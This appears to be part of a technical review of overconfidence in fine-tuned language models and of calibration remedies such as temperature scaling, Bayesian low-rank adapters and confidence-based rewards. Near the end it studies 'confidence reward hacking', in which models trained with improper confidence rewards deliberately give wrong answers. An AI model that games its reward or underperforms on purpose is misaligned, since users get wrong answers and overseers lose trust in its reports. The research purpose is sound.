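*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) begins with errors that calibrated models can't avoid. Nobody can infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model would spread its probability over many dates and be confident in none of them, so these errors are not a failure of calibration. In principle, fine-tuning could teach the model to reply "I don't know" in such cases.

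"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that grading discourages models from admitting ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a very doubtful guess has a higher average score. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score an admission of ignorance below a flawed answer.

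Their remedy is to state a threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's probability of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and the doubtful guess above would score −1.8 on average.

The argument about guessing is sound, but its evidence is limited to a proof and a count of benchmarks. The paper has no experiment comparing models trained under each kind of grading. Benchmarks also affect most training only indirectly, when developers use them to choose which methods and versions to keep. The link is more direct in RLVR, where the reward often uses the same grading.

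A more serious objection is that guessing isn't the same as overconfidence. A student who guesses on every question can still know which answers are guesses. Binary grading neither rewards nor penalizes a model for adding "I'm 30% sure", and a model can give its best answer every time while its token probabilities stay calibrated.

Grading rewards one kind of false certainty if the examiner samples answers at random. If a model correctly assigns probability 0.7 to answer A and 0.3 to answer B, and answers in those proportions, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time. Its samples then all agree, so measuring its confidence by agreement gives 100%. Grading does not reward this false certainty if the examiner always takes the model's most likely answer.

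### More confidence in its own answers

The remaining possible explanation is the chat format, the markers that label text as the user's or the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether a fine-tuned model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The researchers put an answer to an MMLU question in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how likely the answer was to be correct.

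| Way of asking | Extra confidence in the assistant's answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage stated in words | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with 8 to 22 points of extra confidence. The effect also appeared on mathematics and on questions without listed options. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

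The finding is robust, but its interpretation is less certain. The researchers inserted each of the four options into the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the answers were formatted as the model's own even though it hadn't produced them. The question also referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and the opening instructions differed. Either difference in wording might account for part of the gap.

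The effect of the chat format cannot be the main cause of miscalibration either, as the researchers recognise. When they read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, average ECE was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the fine-tuned models without the chat format. Adding the format raised the fine-tuned models' average to 0.220, so more than four fifths of the total increase came from fine-tuning alone.

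Biased reward models might have created the own-answer effect. They reward expressions of confidence in the model's own responses, so a model could learn to express high confidence in its own answers but not in other people's. Researchers could check this by measuring the effect before and after PPO with each of Leng and colleagues' reward models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute both the own-answer effect and the problem described by the grading argument to developers' habit of optimising what they measure, which seldom includes calibration.

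### Which accounts exclude inference?

These accounts are all consistent with the theorem that π* is the optimum of fine-tuning with a KL penalty, but they differ in how much of the overconfidence approximate inference would still have to explain.

Biased reward models, typicality bias and binary grading all explain overconfidence by a fault in the reward. Any algorithm that optimizes that reward will learn the fault, with or without a KL penalty. The inference account adds an estimate of how large the effect will be, since β sets how strongly the target responds to a gap in reward. The three reward-based explanations support the claim that the target is too narrow, but they reduce the need to explain overconfidence by errors in reaching the target.

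A more direct competing explanation is that the training objective is no longer a proper scoring rule. This explains why calibration survives SFT on suitable data but fails after DPO, and it applies equally to training without a KL penalty, where there is no posterior. If an objective's exact optimum is already overconfident, we don't need the errors of approximate inference to explain an overconfident model. I think this account explains more of the calibration measurements than any other here, although it doesn't predict the size of the error, which depends on the details of the reward.

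The inference account can't explain the part of the overconfidence that comes from the own-answer effect. The model's weights and the answer are the same in both conditions, so the spread of the model's answers can't be the reason its confidence changes.

### Four ways to tell them apart

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests whether the weight of the KL penalty matters by changing only β in DPO, on 22,267 questions. ECE was 0.370 at β = 0.2, 0.377 at β = 0.1 and 0.389 at β = 0.05. It rose as β fell, as expected if the target narrows, but the effect is small. At DPO's exact optimum, cutting β to a quarter would quadruple the log-odds that training adds to a preferred response, but the model's margin on the first token rose only from 3.79 to 4.07. Either training stopped far short of its optimum or most of the overconfidence didn't depend on β. The result also can't separate the inference account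 from explanations based on a faulty reward, since a weaker penalty gives any faulty reward more influence.

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one tests the popular idea that reverse KL causes overconfidence because it is mode-seeking. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends DPO to other divergences and finds that reverse KL usually gives the best alignment but reduces diversity. It also proves that the divergence between two models bounds the difference in their ECE, though the bound doesn't show which model is better calibrated. Under the narrow-target account, switching to forward KL should improve calibration only modestly. In the earlier example, where a network can't tell the questions apart and A is right 60% of the time, the best solution at β = 0.1 gave A a probability of 88%. A forward penalty lowers this to 81%, which is still above 60%.

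If the reward is the problem, a reward based on a proper scoring rule should produce honest stated confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), Qwen 2.5-3B was well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score, and overconfident after training with rewards that punished false confidence less. So reinforcement learning doesn't cause overconfidence with every reward. This result is consistent with the narrow-target account, because the target for a reward based on a proper scoring rule peaks at the honest report. The account also implies that a smaller β should improve calibration with such a reward, the opposite of its effect with preference rewards. An experiment that varied both β and the reward would therefore be more informative than one that varied only one of them.

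Changing who is said to have written the answer isolates the own-answer effect, and most of the other accounts predict no change.

| Account | Smaller β | Forward KL penalty instead of reverse | Proper-scoring reward for stated confidence | Same answer attributed to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with a narrow target | More overconfidence with preference rewards, less with a proper-scoring reward | Slightly less overconfidence | Honest stated confidence | No change |
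| Mode-seeking by reverse KL | No fixed direction | Much less overconfidence | Honest stated confidence, but answers still too alike | No change |
| Loss of a proper scoring rule | More overconfidence | Overconfidence remains | Honest stated confidence | No change |
| Reward model that favours confident wording | Higher stated confidence | Slightly lower stated confidence | Honest, if it replaces the biased reward | Lower confidence, if the habit covers only the model's own answers |
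| Typicality bias | Answers more alike, by the power 1 + α/β | Weaker sharpening | Answers still too alike if the preference reward remains | No change |
| No credit for "I don't know" | More guessing | Guessing remains | Honest stated confidence, but still guesses if abstaining earns nothing | No change |
| Own-answer effect | No change | No change | No fixed direction | Lower confidence |
| **Tested?** | Yes, in DPO: slightly more overconfidence | Yes, for diversity: reverse KL gives less | Yes: well calibrated with Brier-type rewards | Yes: lower confidence in six open models and GPT-5.2 |

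## Does inference over a model's weights reduce overconfidence?

A faulty reward or loss can make a model overconfident no matter how much data it learns from. Small datasets are another cause of overconfidence, because many settings of the weights fit the data and ordinary fine-tuning keeps only one. Researchers have found practical ways to approximate the Bayesian average over those settings for language models, and their results show how much of the overconfidence averaging can remove.

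### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three settings of the weights are equally plausible after fine-tuning, and they assign an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.4. Ordinary training could easily return the first setting. The Bayesian prediction is the average of the three probabilities, 0.76. If the settings had assigned 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the average would have been 0.98. Averaging therefore lowers confidence mainly on questions that the training data leave open.

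Averaging the three settings' predictions also reduces log loss, from an average of 0.34 across the settings to 0.27 if the answer is right, and from 2.47 to 1.44 if it is wrong.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary fine-tuning, without this averaging, can make log loss much worse even as accuracy improves. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%, but log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76. On a small version of Winogrande, a commonsense test with two options per question, accuracy rose from 51% to 76%, but log loss rose from 1.66 to 2.61. Assigning 50% to each option would give a log loss of 0.69. The models were trained on correct answers with a proper scoring rule, so the cause can't be a biased reward or an improper loss.

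### Low-rank adapters

Approximating a posterior over billions of weights well takes too much computation, so most researchers approximate one over the weights of a low-rank adapter (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trained correction BA, the product of two smaller matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model's behaviour.

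The restriction to low rank may itself help calibration. In most of the experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a single model with LoRA was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 full models, and raising the rank too far made calibration worse.

### From one adapter to many

**The Laplace approximation** starts from a finished adapter. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, call their version Laplace-LoRA. It works like this:

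1. Fine-tune the adapter as usual.
2. Measure the curvature, which is how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their trained values, and add the precision of the prior (one over its variance).
3. Invert the result to get the covariance of a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. For a single weight with curvature 24 and prior precision 1, the variance is 1/25.
4. For a new question, treat the scores of the possible answers as a linear function of the weights. The Gaussian over weights then gives a Gaussian over scores. Draw scores from it, convert them to probabilities and average.

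If a model assigns 99% probability to one of two options, its log-odds are 4.6. If those log-odds have a standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability is about 91%. The favoured option stays the same, so confidence falls without loss of accuracy.

The adapters for Llama 2-7B have about 6 million parameters, so a full covariance matrix would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues approximate the correlations within each layer and ignore those between layers.

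**Variational adapters** learn the spread during training. In *BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), every entry of A has its own mean and standard deviation. Each training step draws a random A, estimates the ELBO and adjusts the means, the standard deviations and B. After training, the model averages its predictions over ten draws of A. Each entry of B has a single learned value, because noise in both matrices would make early training unstable. The approximation is mean-field over A, but multiplying by B creates correlations in the full weight matrix.

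Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, get a similar posterior over both matrices by changing only the optimiser. Theirs, called IVON, keeps a running estimate h of each weight's curvature to set its step sizes. The same estimate gives the weight's variance:

v = 1/(λ(h + δ))

Here δ is the strength of weight decay and λ acts as the number of training examples. Setting λ above the actual number of examples gives a cold posterior. After training, Cong and colleagues also zeroed the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances.

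In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a trained adapter, which needs no gradients. They search for the largest amount of noise that changes the adapter's log loss on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%. They prove that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to variational inference with some weight on the KL term. The 0.3% tolerance determines that weight, so choosing the tolerance also sets the width of the posterior. The proof also centres the prior on the trained weights, which nobody could know before seeing the data.

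**Ensembles** average the predictions of several adapters trained from different random starts. Keeping five full language models in memory is often impossible, but many adapters can share one frozen model, as Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trains five adapters for Mistral-7B with a penalty that makes the pre-trained model the prior.

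Several methods from 2026 represent uncertainty with fewer parameters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off whole ranks of the adapter, so a rank-8 adapter needs eight switches. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) puts a distribution only over the last layer. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of a last-layer distribution depends on how the prior is set. In their full Laplace approximation, almost all the uncertainty came from earlier layers. A last-layer version lowered average ECE only from 0.198 to 0.158 when they set the prior from the training data, but it did nearly as well as the full version when they tuned the prior on held-out data.

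Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report reducing ECE by 84% in the best case on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 1.2 times the usual training resources. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Langevin sampling, which adds noise to gradient steps to sample weights from the posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian.

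### Compared with temperature scaling

A simpler remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-probabilities by one number fitted on held-out data. Yang and colleagues compared it with Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2-7B. The familiar columns show averages over six multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, each with its own adapter. For the shifted columns, they trained on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested on MMLU questions about computer science, engineering, law and health.

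| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Log loss, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted | Log loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 0.180 | 1.42 | 43.3% | 0.236 | 1.53 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 | 43.3% | 0.182 | 1.41 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 | 43.4% | 0.172 | 1.39 |

Laplace-LoRA has the best averages, but temperature scaling achieves more than 80% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in ECE on both kinds of data. Neither does well on the shifted questions. Laplace-LoRA picks the right option far more often than chance on these questions, but its log loss is 1.39, the same as that of a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%.

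Laplace-LoRA can also work without held-out data, which is useful when examples are scarce. In that setting it lowered average ECE from 0.198 to 0.051, while an ensemble of three adapters lowered it to 0.152. The ensemble also raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Adapters that start from the same model and overfit the same few examples may agree too often for averaging to improve calibration much.

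Samplawski and colleagues tested the methods independently on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with both BLoB and noise added after training at every model size. They argue that such tests can hardly distinguish between the methods, because the models already answer most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

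They also added heavy noise to medical images and looked at the questions the models got wrong. Ordinary adapters remained confident in their wrong answers. Most of the Bayesian methods were much less confident, but temperature scaling again did about as well.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging?

Variational training also produces the posterior mean, a single setting of the weights. Cong and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with the mean alone and with ten draws from the posterior. The training data was again OpenBookQA, and the shifted questions were college-level science, computing and mathematics questions from MMLU.

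| | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Log loss, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted | Log loss, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 | 42.1% | 0.342 | 2.16 |
| Laplace, correlated weights | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 | 42.1% | 0.119 | 1.37 |
| Laplace, independent weights | 76.4% | 0.199 | 0.69 | 42.1% | 0.084 | 1.30 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 | 41.2% | 0.162 | 1.33 |
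| BLoB, ten draws | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 | 39.6% | 0.120 | 1.29 |
| IVON, mean only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 0.131 | 1.29 |
| IVON, ten draws | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 | 41.8% | 0.120 | 1.27 |

For both BLoB and IVON, the mean alone accounts for about three fifths of the reduction in ECE on familiar questions. On shifted questions, it accounts for 81% with BLoB and 95% with IVON. Most of the improvement comes from a better single model rather than from averaging over many. Noise during training probably discourages extreme confidence, because a small change in the weights can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one with a very high loss. Cong and colleagues found that IVON's pruning also improved calibration.

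Averaging has a clearer use in deciding what a model should learn next. Suppose two questions both have an averaged probability of 0.5 for "yes". On the first, every setting of the weights gives 0.5, so the question may be ambiguous. On the second, half the settings give 0.99 and half give 0.01, so the model lacks information that more data could supply. The amount of disagreement between settings distinguishes the two questions.

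Samplawski and colleagues used this disagreement to choose training examples, ten at a time, for a task of matching plots to equations. For ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling, they chose examples by the entropy of a single model's predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had lower log loss than these two baselines.

### Computing cost

| Method | Extra training time | Work for each answer |
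|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Fitting one number on held-out data | One pass through the model |
| Laplace-LoRA | 2% to 14% | Slower than one ordinary pass, with much more memory |
| BLoB | 8% to 21% | Ten passes, or one with the mean |
| IVON | Under 1% | Ten passes, or one with the mean |
| Noise added after training | 13% to 131% | Ten passes |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 900% | Ten passes |

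The times for Laplace-LoRA include ten curvature estimates, and Yang and colleagues expect an overhead of about 1% if developers need only one. Its main overhead comes when the model answers questions, and Samplawski and colleagues found that its memory use at that stage grows steeply with the size of the model. On a sentiment classification task, *LoRA-Ensemble* reports answers more than ten times faster than Laplace-LoRA's, with better accuracy and log loss but slightly worse ECE.

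The search for a noise level always uses 500 examples, so it takes longer than training on the smallest dataset but much less time than training on the largest.

### Do the predicted biases appear?

According to the theory for linear models, treating weights as independent should make predictions underconfident on familiar data and overconfident on some unfamiliar data. The Laplace approximation with independent weights is the closest test because it uses the mean-field formula, setting each weight's variance to one over its own precision.

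The results on familiar data fit the theory. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, the version with independent weights had an accuracy of 80.5% and an ECE of 0.345. If all of that error were overconfidence, the average confidence would have to be 115%, so part of it must be underconfidence. Keeping the correlations within layers reduced the ECE to 0.151. But ignoring correlations may not be the whole cause, because Yang and colleagues got much better results with independent weights after tuning the prior on held-out data.

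The results on shifted data don't fit the theory. The two versions were equally accurate, but ECE was lower with independent weights (0.084 against 0.119). If both were overconfident, which is likely but can't be confirmed from ECE alone, then ignoring correlations made the model less confident, while the theory predicts it would become more confident. One possible reason is that the theory uses "unfamiliar" to mean directions that the training data barely cover, and college questions in the same multiple-choice format may not lie in those directions.

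BLoB's result fits the predicted pattern, but the width of its posterior need not be the cause, because calibration gets worse whenever accuracy falls faster than confidence. Wang and colleagues trained BLoB on OpenBookQA, where its ECE was 0.038, and found an ECE of 0.183 on college physics. Ordinary fine-tuning, which has no posterior, went from 0.126 to 0.296 on the same questions.

IVON's result on familiar data contradicts the prediction. Its log loss on the small Winogrande set was 1.04. With two options, calibrated or underconfident predictions can't have an average log loss above 0.69, so IVON was still overconfident. Cong and colleagues divided its posterior variances by ten before testing it on shifted questions, and ECE barely changed, from 0.120 to 0.119. The posterior was apparently already so narrow that narrowing it further hardly affected calibration.

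Work on smaller networks doesn't settle the question either. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field inference can give far too confident predictions between separate clusters of training data. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that this problem is limited to networks with a single hidden layer, and that deeper ones can represent the missing uncertainty. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022) proves that very wide networks with some activation functions revert to the prior, as already described, which would make predictions underconfident everywhere. None of these results transfers directly to adapters, which adjust a deep, wide network that is already pretrained.

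A better test would compare predictive variances with those from a nearly exact posterior for a small adapter, on familiar and shifted questions. Long runs of a Langevin sampler might supply that posterior. ECE can't replace this comparison because it doesn't separate errors in the posterior from other causes of miscalibration.

### Little evidence about RLHF

Nearly all these experiments use SFT on classification tasks with roughly 600 to 10,000 examples. Wang and colleagues say that using BLoB for text generation needs further study. Cong and colleagues did train Qwen-2.5-3B to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.7%, but they didn't report calibration on that task.

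The benefit also shrinks with more data. When Samplawski and colleagues enlarged the Winogrande training set, the Bayesian methods and ordinary fine-tuning converged to similar results, as expected, since more data leave fewer plausible settings of the weights. Chat models are often trained on far larger sets, as Olmo 3 Think was, so uncertainty about the weights probably explains less of their overconfidence on familiar questions.

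Averaging over plausible settings of the weights can't correct a target distribution that is too narrow. With plentiful data, every such setting would come close to that target, and so would their average.

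## Which methods restore calibrated confidence?

Most attempts to restore calibration adjust the model's confidence directly rather than averaging over many settings of the weights. The ones that need the least compute rescale a finished model's probabilities. Others train the model further on questions with known answers, or change the reward so that it is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly.

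### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides a model's log-probabilities by one number, T. Developers choose the T with the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. A T above 1 lowers confidence but leaves accuracy unchanged.

Suppose a base model is calibrated on yes-or-no questions and gives a third of its answers 60% confidence, a third 75% and a third 90%. Fine-tuning might cube its probabilities, which triples the log-odds, or it might add 2 to the log-odds of every favoured answer, as a reward gap of 0.2 would at β = 0.1. The accuracy stays the same in both cases:

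| Accuracy | Confidence after cubing | Cubed, then T = 3 | Confidence after adding 2 | Added 2, then T = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 60% | 92% | 71% |
| 75% | 96% | 75% | 96% | 76% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 83% |

Setting the temperature to T = 3 fully corrects the cubed model's calibration. The other model would need T = 5.9 on the hardest questions and T = 1.9 on the easiest. The best single value, about 2.7, cuts its ECE from 0.20 to 0.06 but leaves it overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

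The same thing happens in general. Applied to the exact target of fine-tuning, temperature scaling gives

π*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y)/(βT))

This equals the reference model only if

r(y) = β(T − 1) log π_ref(y) + constant

The target is then the reference model raised to the power T. Typicality bias among equally good answers produces a target of this form, with T = 1 + α/β. If the reward also measures quality, the target no longer has this form, and returning fully to the reference model would discard what the model had learned.

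Training with an entropy bonus of β(T − 1) would give the same scaled target, according to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula. Temperature scaling would therefore be the first remedy to try if the inference diagnosis is right, since it warms a posterior that is too cold. But it also worked for Guo and colleagues on image classifiers, which had no KL penalty or reference model, so its success with language models is weak evidence for the diagnosis.

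Free-form answers complicate temperature scaling because language models apply temperature one token at a time. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes calibration on the next token from calibration on the meaning of an answer. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and otherwise starts with "It", after which two continuations are equally likely. At T = 2, scaling the probabilities of whole answers would give "Canberra" 46%, but scaling token by token gives it 55%. A single temperature may therefore fail to recover the reference model's answers even when the target distribution is an exact power of the reference model's distribution.

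### A temperature for every token

If fine-tuning distorts some predictions more than others, the temperature could vary between predictions too. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small add-on to predict a temperature for each token from the model's internal features. This method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three tests.

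Newer evidence from a related task is less encouraging. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) adjusts a small model so that its next-token predictions match those of a larger one. With hindsight, choosing the best temperature for each token would have helped a great deal, and choosing only between 0 and 1 would have captured 70% to 76% of that gain. But networks trained to predict the best temperature in advance did no better than a single global temperature, and sometimes slightly worse.

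### Using the base model as a calibrator

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used the base model's probabilities instead of labels. They chose the temperature for the fine-tuned model that minimizes its forward KL divergence from the base model.

Fitting the fine-tuned model's temperature to match the base model's confidence overcorrects when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the base model gives B 70% and the fine-tuned model gives A 95%. No temperature can put B ahead, so the closest the fine-tuned model can get is 50% each, at an infinite temperature. Questions like this raise the fitted temperature and make the model underconfident everywhere. DACA avoids this by fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree. Both models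 have the same accuracy on those questions, so confidence that is calibrated for the base model is also calibrated for the fine-tuned model.

DACA lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on the 57 subjects of MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than temperature scaling with labels (0.098). It also lowered GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070, using the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the calibrator.

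The inference diagnosis would also suggest this method, because it compares the posterior with its prior. But Gemma, the base model used with GPT-4o, was not GPT-4o's prior. It served only as a calibrated measure of each question's difficulty, and the method would work the same way if fine-tuning were unrelated to Bayes' rule.

A weakness of DACA is that it fits its temperature only on questions where the two models agree, then applies it to all questions. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, so a base model that is calibrated over all questions may be underconfident on the ones used for fitting.

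A follow-up paper, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tries to use the questions on which the two models disagree. Luo, Wang and colleagues read off a prediction at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned version. When the final answers agreed, the two models' predictions were similar at every layer and the fine-tuned model was just more confident at the end, as sharpening would predict. When the answers differed, the predictions split abruptly at one intermediate layer. Their method, Dual-Align, therefore adds a second comparison, of how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split, and gives it more weight when the answers differ. The method still produces a single temperature. For the fine-tuned Llama, ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.078 with DACA and 0.029 with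 Dual-Align, compared with 0.015 for a temperature fitted on labels. For Gemma-3-27B, it fell from 0.238 to 0.168 with DACA and 0.052 with Dual-Align.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

A temperature can't improve the order in which a model ranks the options. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained their four overconfident models further, on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning, though in its basic form it is ordinary SFT. A heavier version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. ECE on the mixed exams changed as follows:

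| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Basic version | Heavier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

The basic version raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points and the heavier one by 17 to 23. But the two versions scored about the same on ARC-Challenge, so the models may mostly have learned features of the three exam datasets.

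Xiao and colleagues explain the difference in ECE with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can have with no calibration error. Below this threshold, in the calibratable regime, a model can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some error is unavoidable. They place the original models in the calibratable regime and the heavily trained ones in the non-calibratable regime.

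The threshold is hard to determine. Two of the proofs by Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution. Such a model could be always right and always certain, with no calibration error, so the threshold would be 100% and the second regime would be empty. A lower threshold has to come from the limits of a particular network, and Xiao and colleagues leave open how to calculate it, so the regimes describe the results but don't yet predict them.

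For the heavier version, they estimate the right confidence during training:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's current confidence.
2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin.
3. Train the model on the correct answers while also pulling its confidence in each bin towards that accuracy.
4. Repeat with the updated model.

Without the correct answers in step 3, the penalty drove the model to random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

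The method ignores the reference model and the reward, so the inference diagnosis would not have suggested any of this. It is a natural approach if miscalibration comes from no longer training with a proper scoring rule, and the good results of SFT after reinforcement learning in *Know When You're Wrong* also support that explanation.

A later comparison raises doubts about the method's reliability. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper, applied calibration-aware fine-tuning to the same four models with 2,000 training questions of a similar kind. All four ended with an ECE of about 0.24. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points this time, which suggests that the models fitted their training questions more closely. Once a model answers the questions in a small dataset correctly, it can keep lowering its log loss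 by becoming more confident, so fine-tuning that improves calibration at first can damage it if training continues.

### Why a Brier term makes honesty pay

Instead of repairing a model afterwards, developers can change what reinforcement learning rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and used the reward

R = z − (q − z)²

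where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR. To see what it encourages, take an answer that is right with probability p. The average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so an honest report maximizes the average reward for any answer. That reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.40. Giving another answer with a 30% chance and reporting that honestly gives only 0.09.

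In the RLCR experiments, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after some of the necessary paragraphs had been removed. With the ordinary correctness reward, accuracy was 63.0%, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.37, and AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE was 0.03, and AUROC was 0.69. A second language model trained only to predict whether the first was right had an ECE of 0.07 and required roughly twice the computation. On mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

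The inference diagnosis correctly places the fault in the target distribution and implies that a better reward is needed, but it doesn't identify which one. That choice comes from the theory of proper scoring rules. Damani and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, so their success did not depend on a prior.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR needs its correctness term because the Brier term alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. With only the Brier term, an answer that has a 70% chance of being correct, given with 70% confidence, earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this strategy confidence reward hacking and works out which rewards prevent it.

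Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If reporting confidence honestly is optimal, the best average reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), and its slope as p rises is f(p) − g(p). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore always has a higher average reward if f(q) is greater than g(q) at every confidence. Under a proper scoring rule this gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it at zero confidence. In RLCR, right and wrong answers both get 0 there, which just meets the condition. If the Brier term is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 and a wrong one 0, and the model does best by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss in place of the Brier term, the threshold is about 65%.

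The predictions held when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA with some of the sources removed:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

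Accuracy fell most, proportionally, on the hard questions, where a deliberate error is most advantageous. Some models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence, which the grader counted as wrong, though a user might welcome it. Reducing the weight of the log loss to about a fifth removed the problem in practice.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

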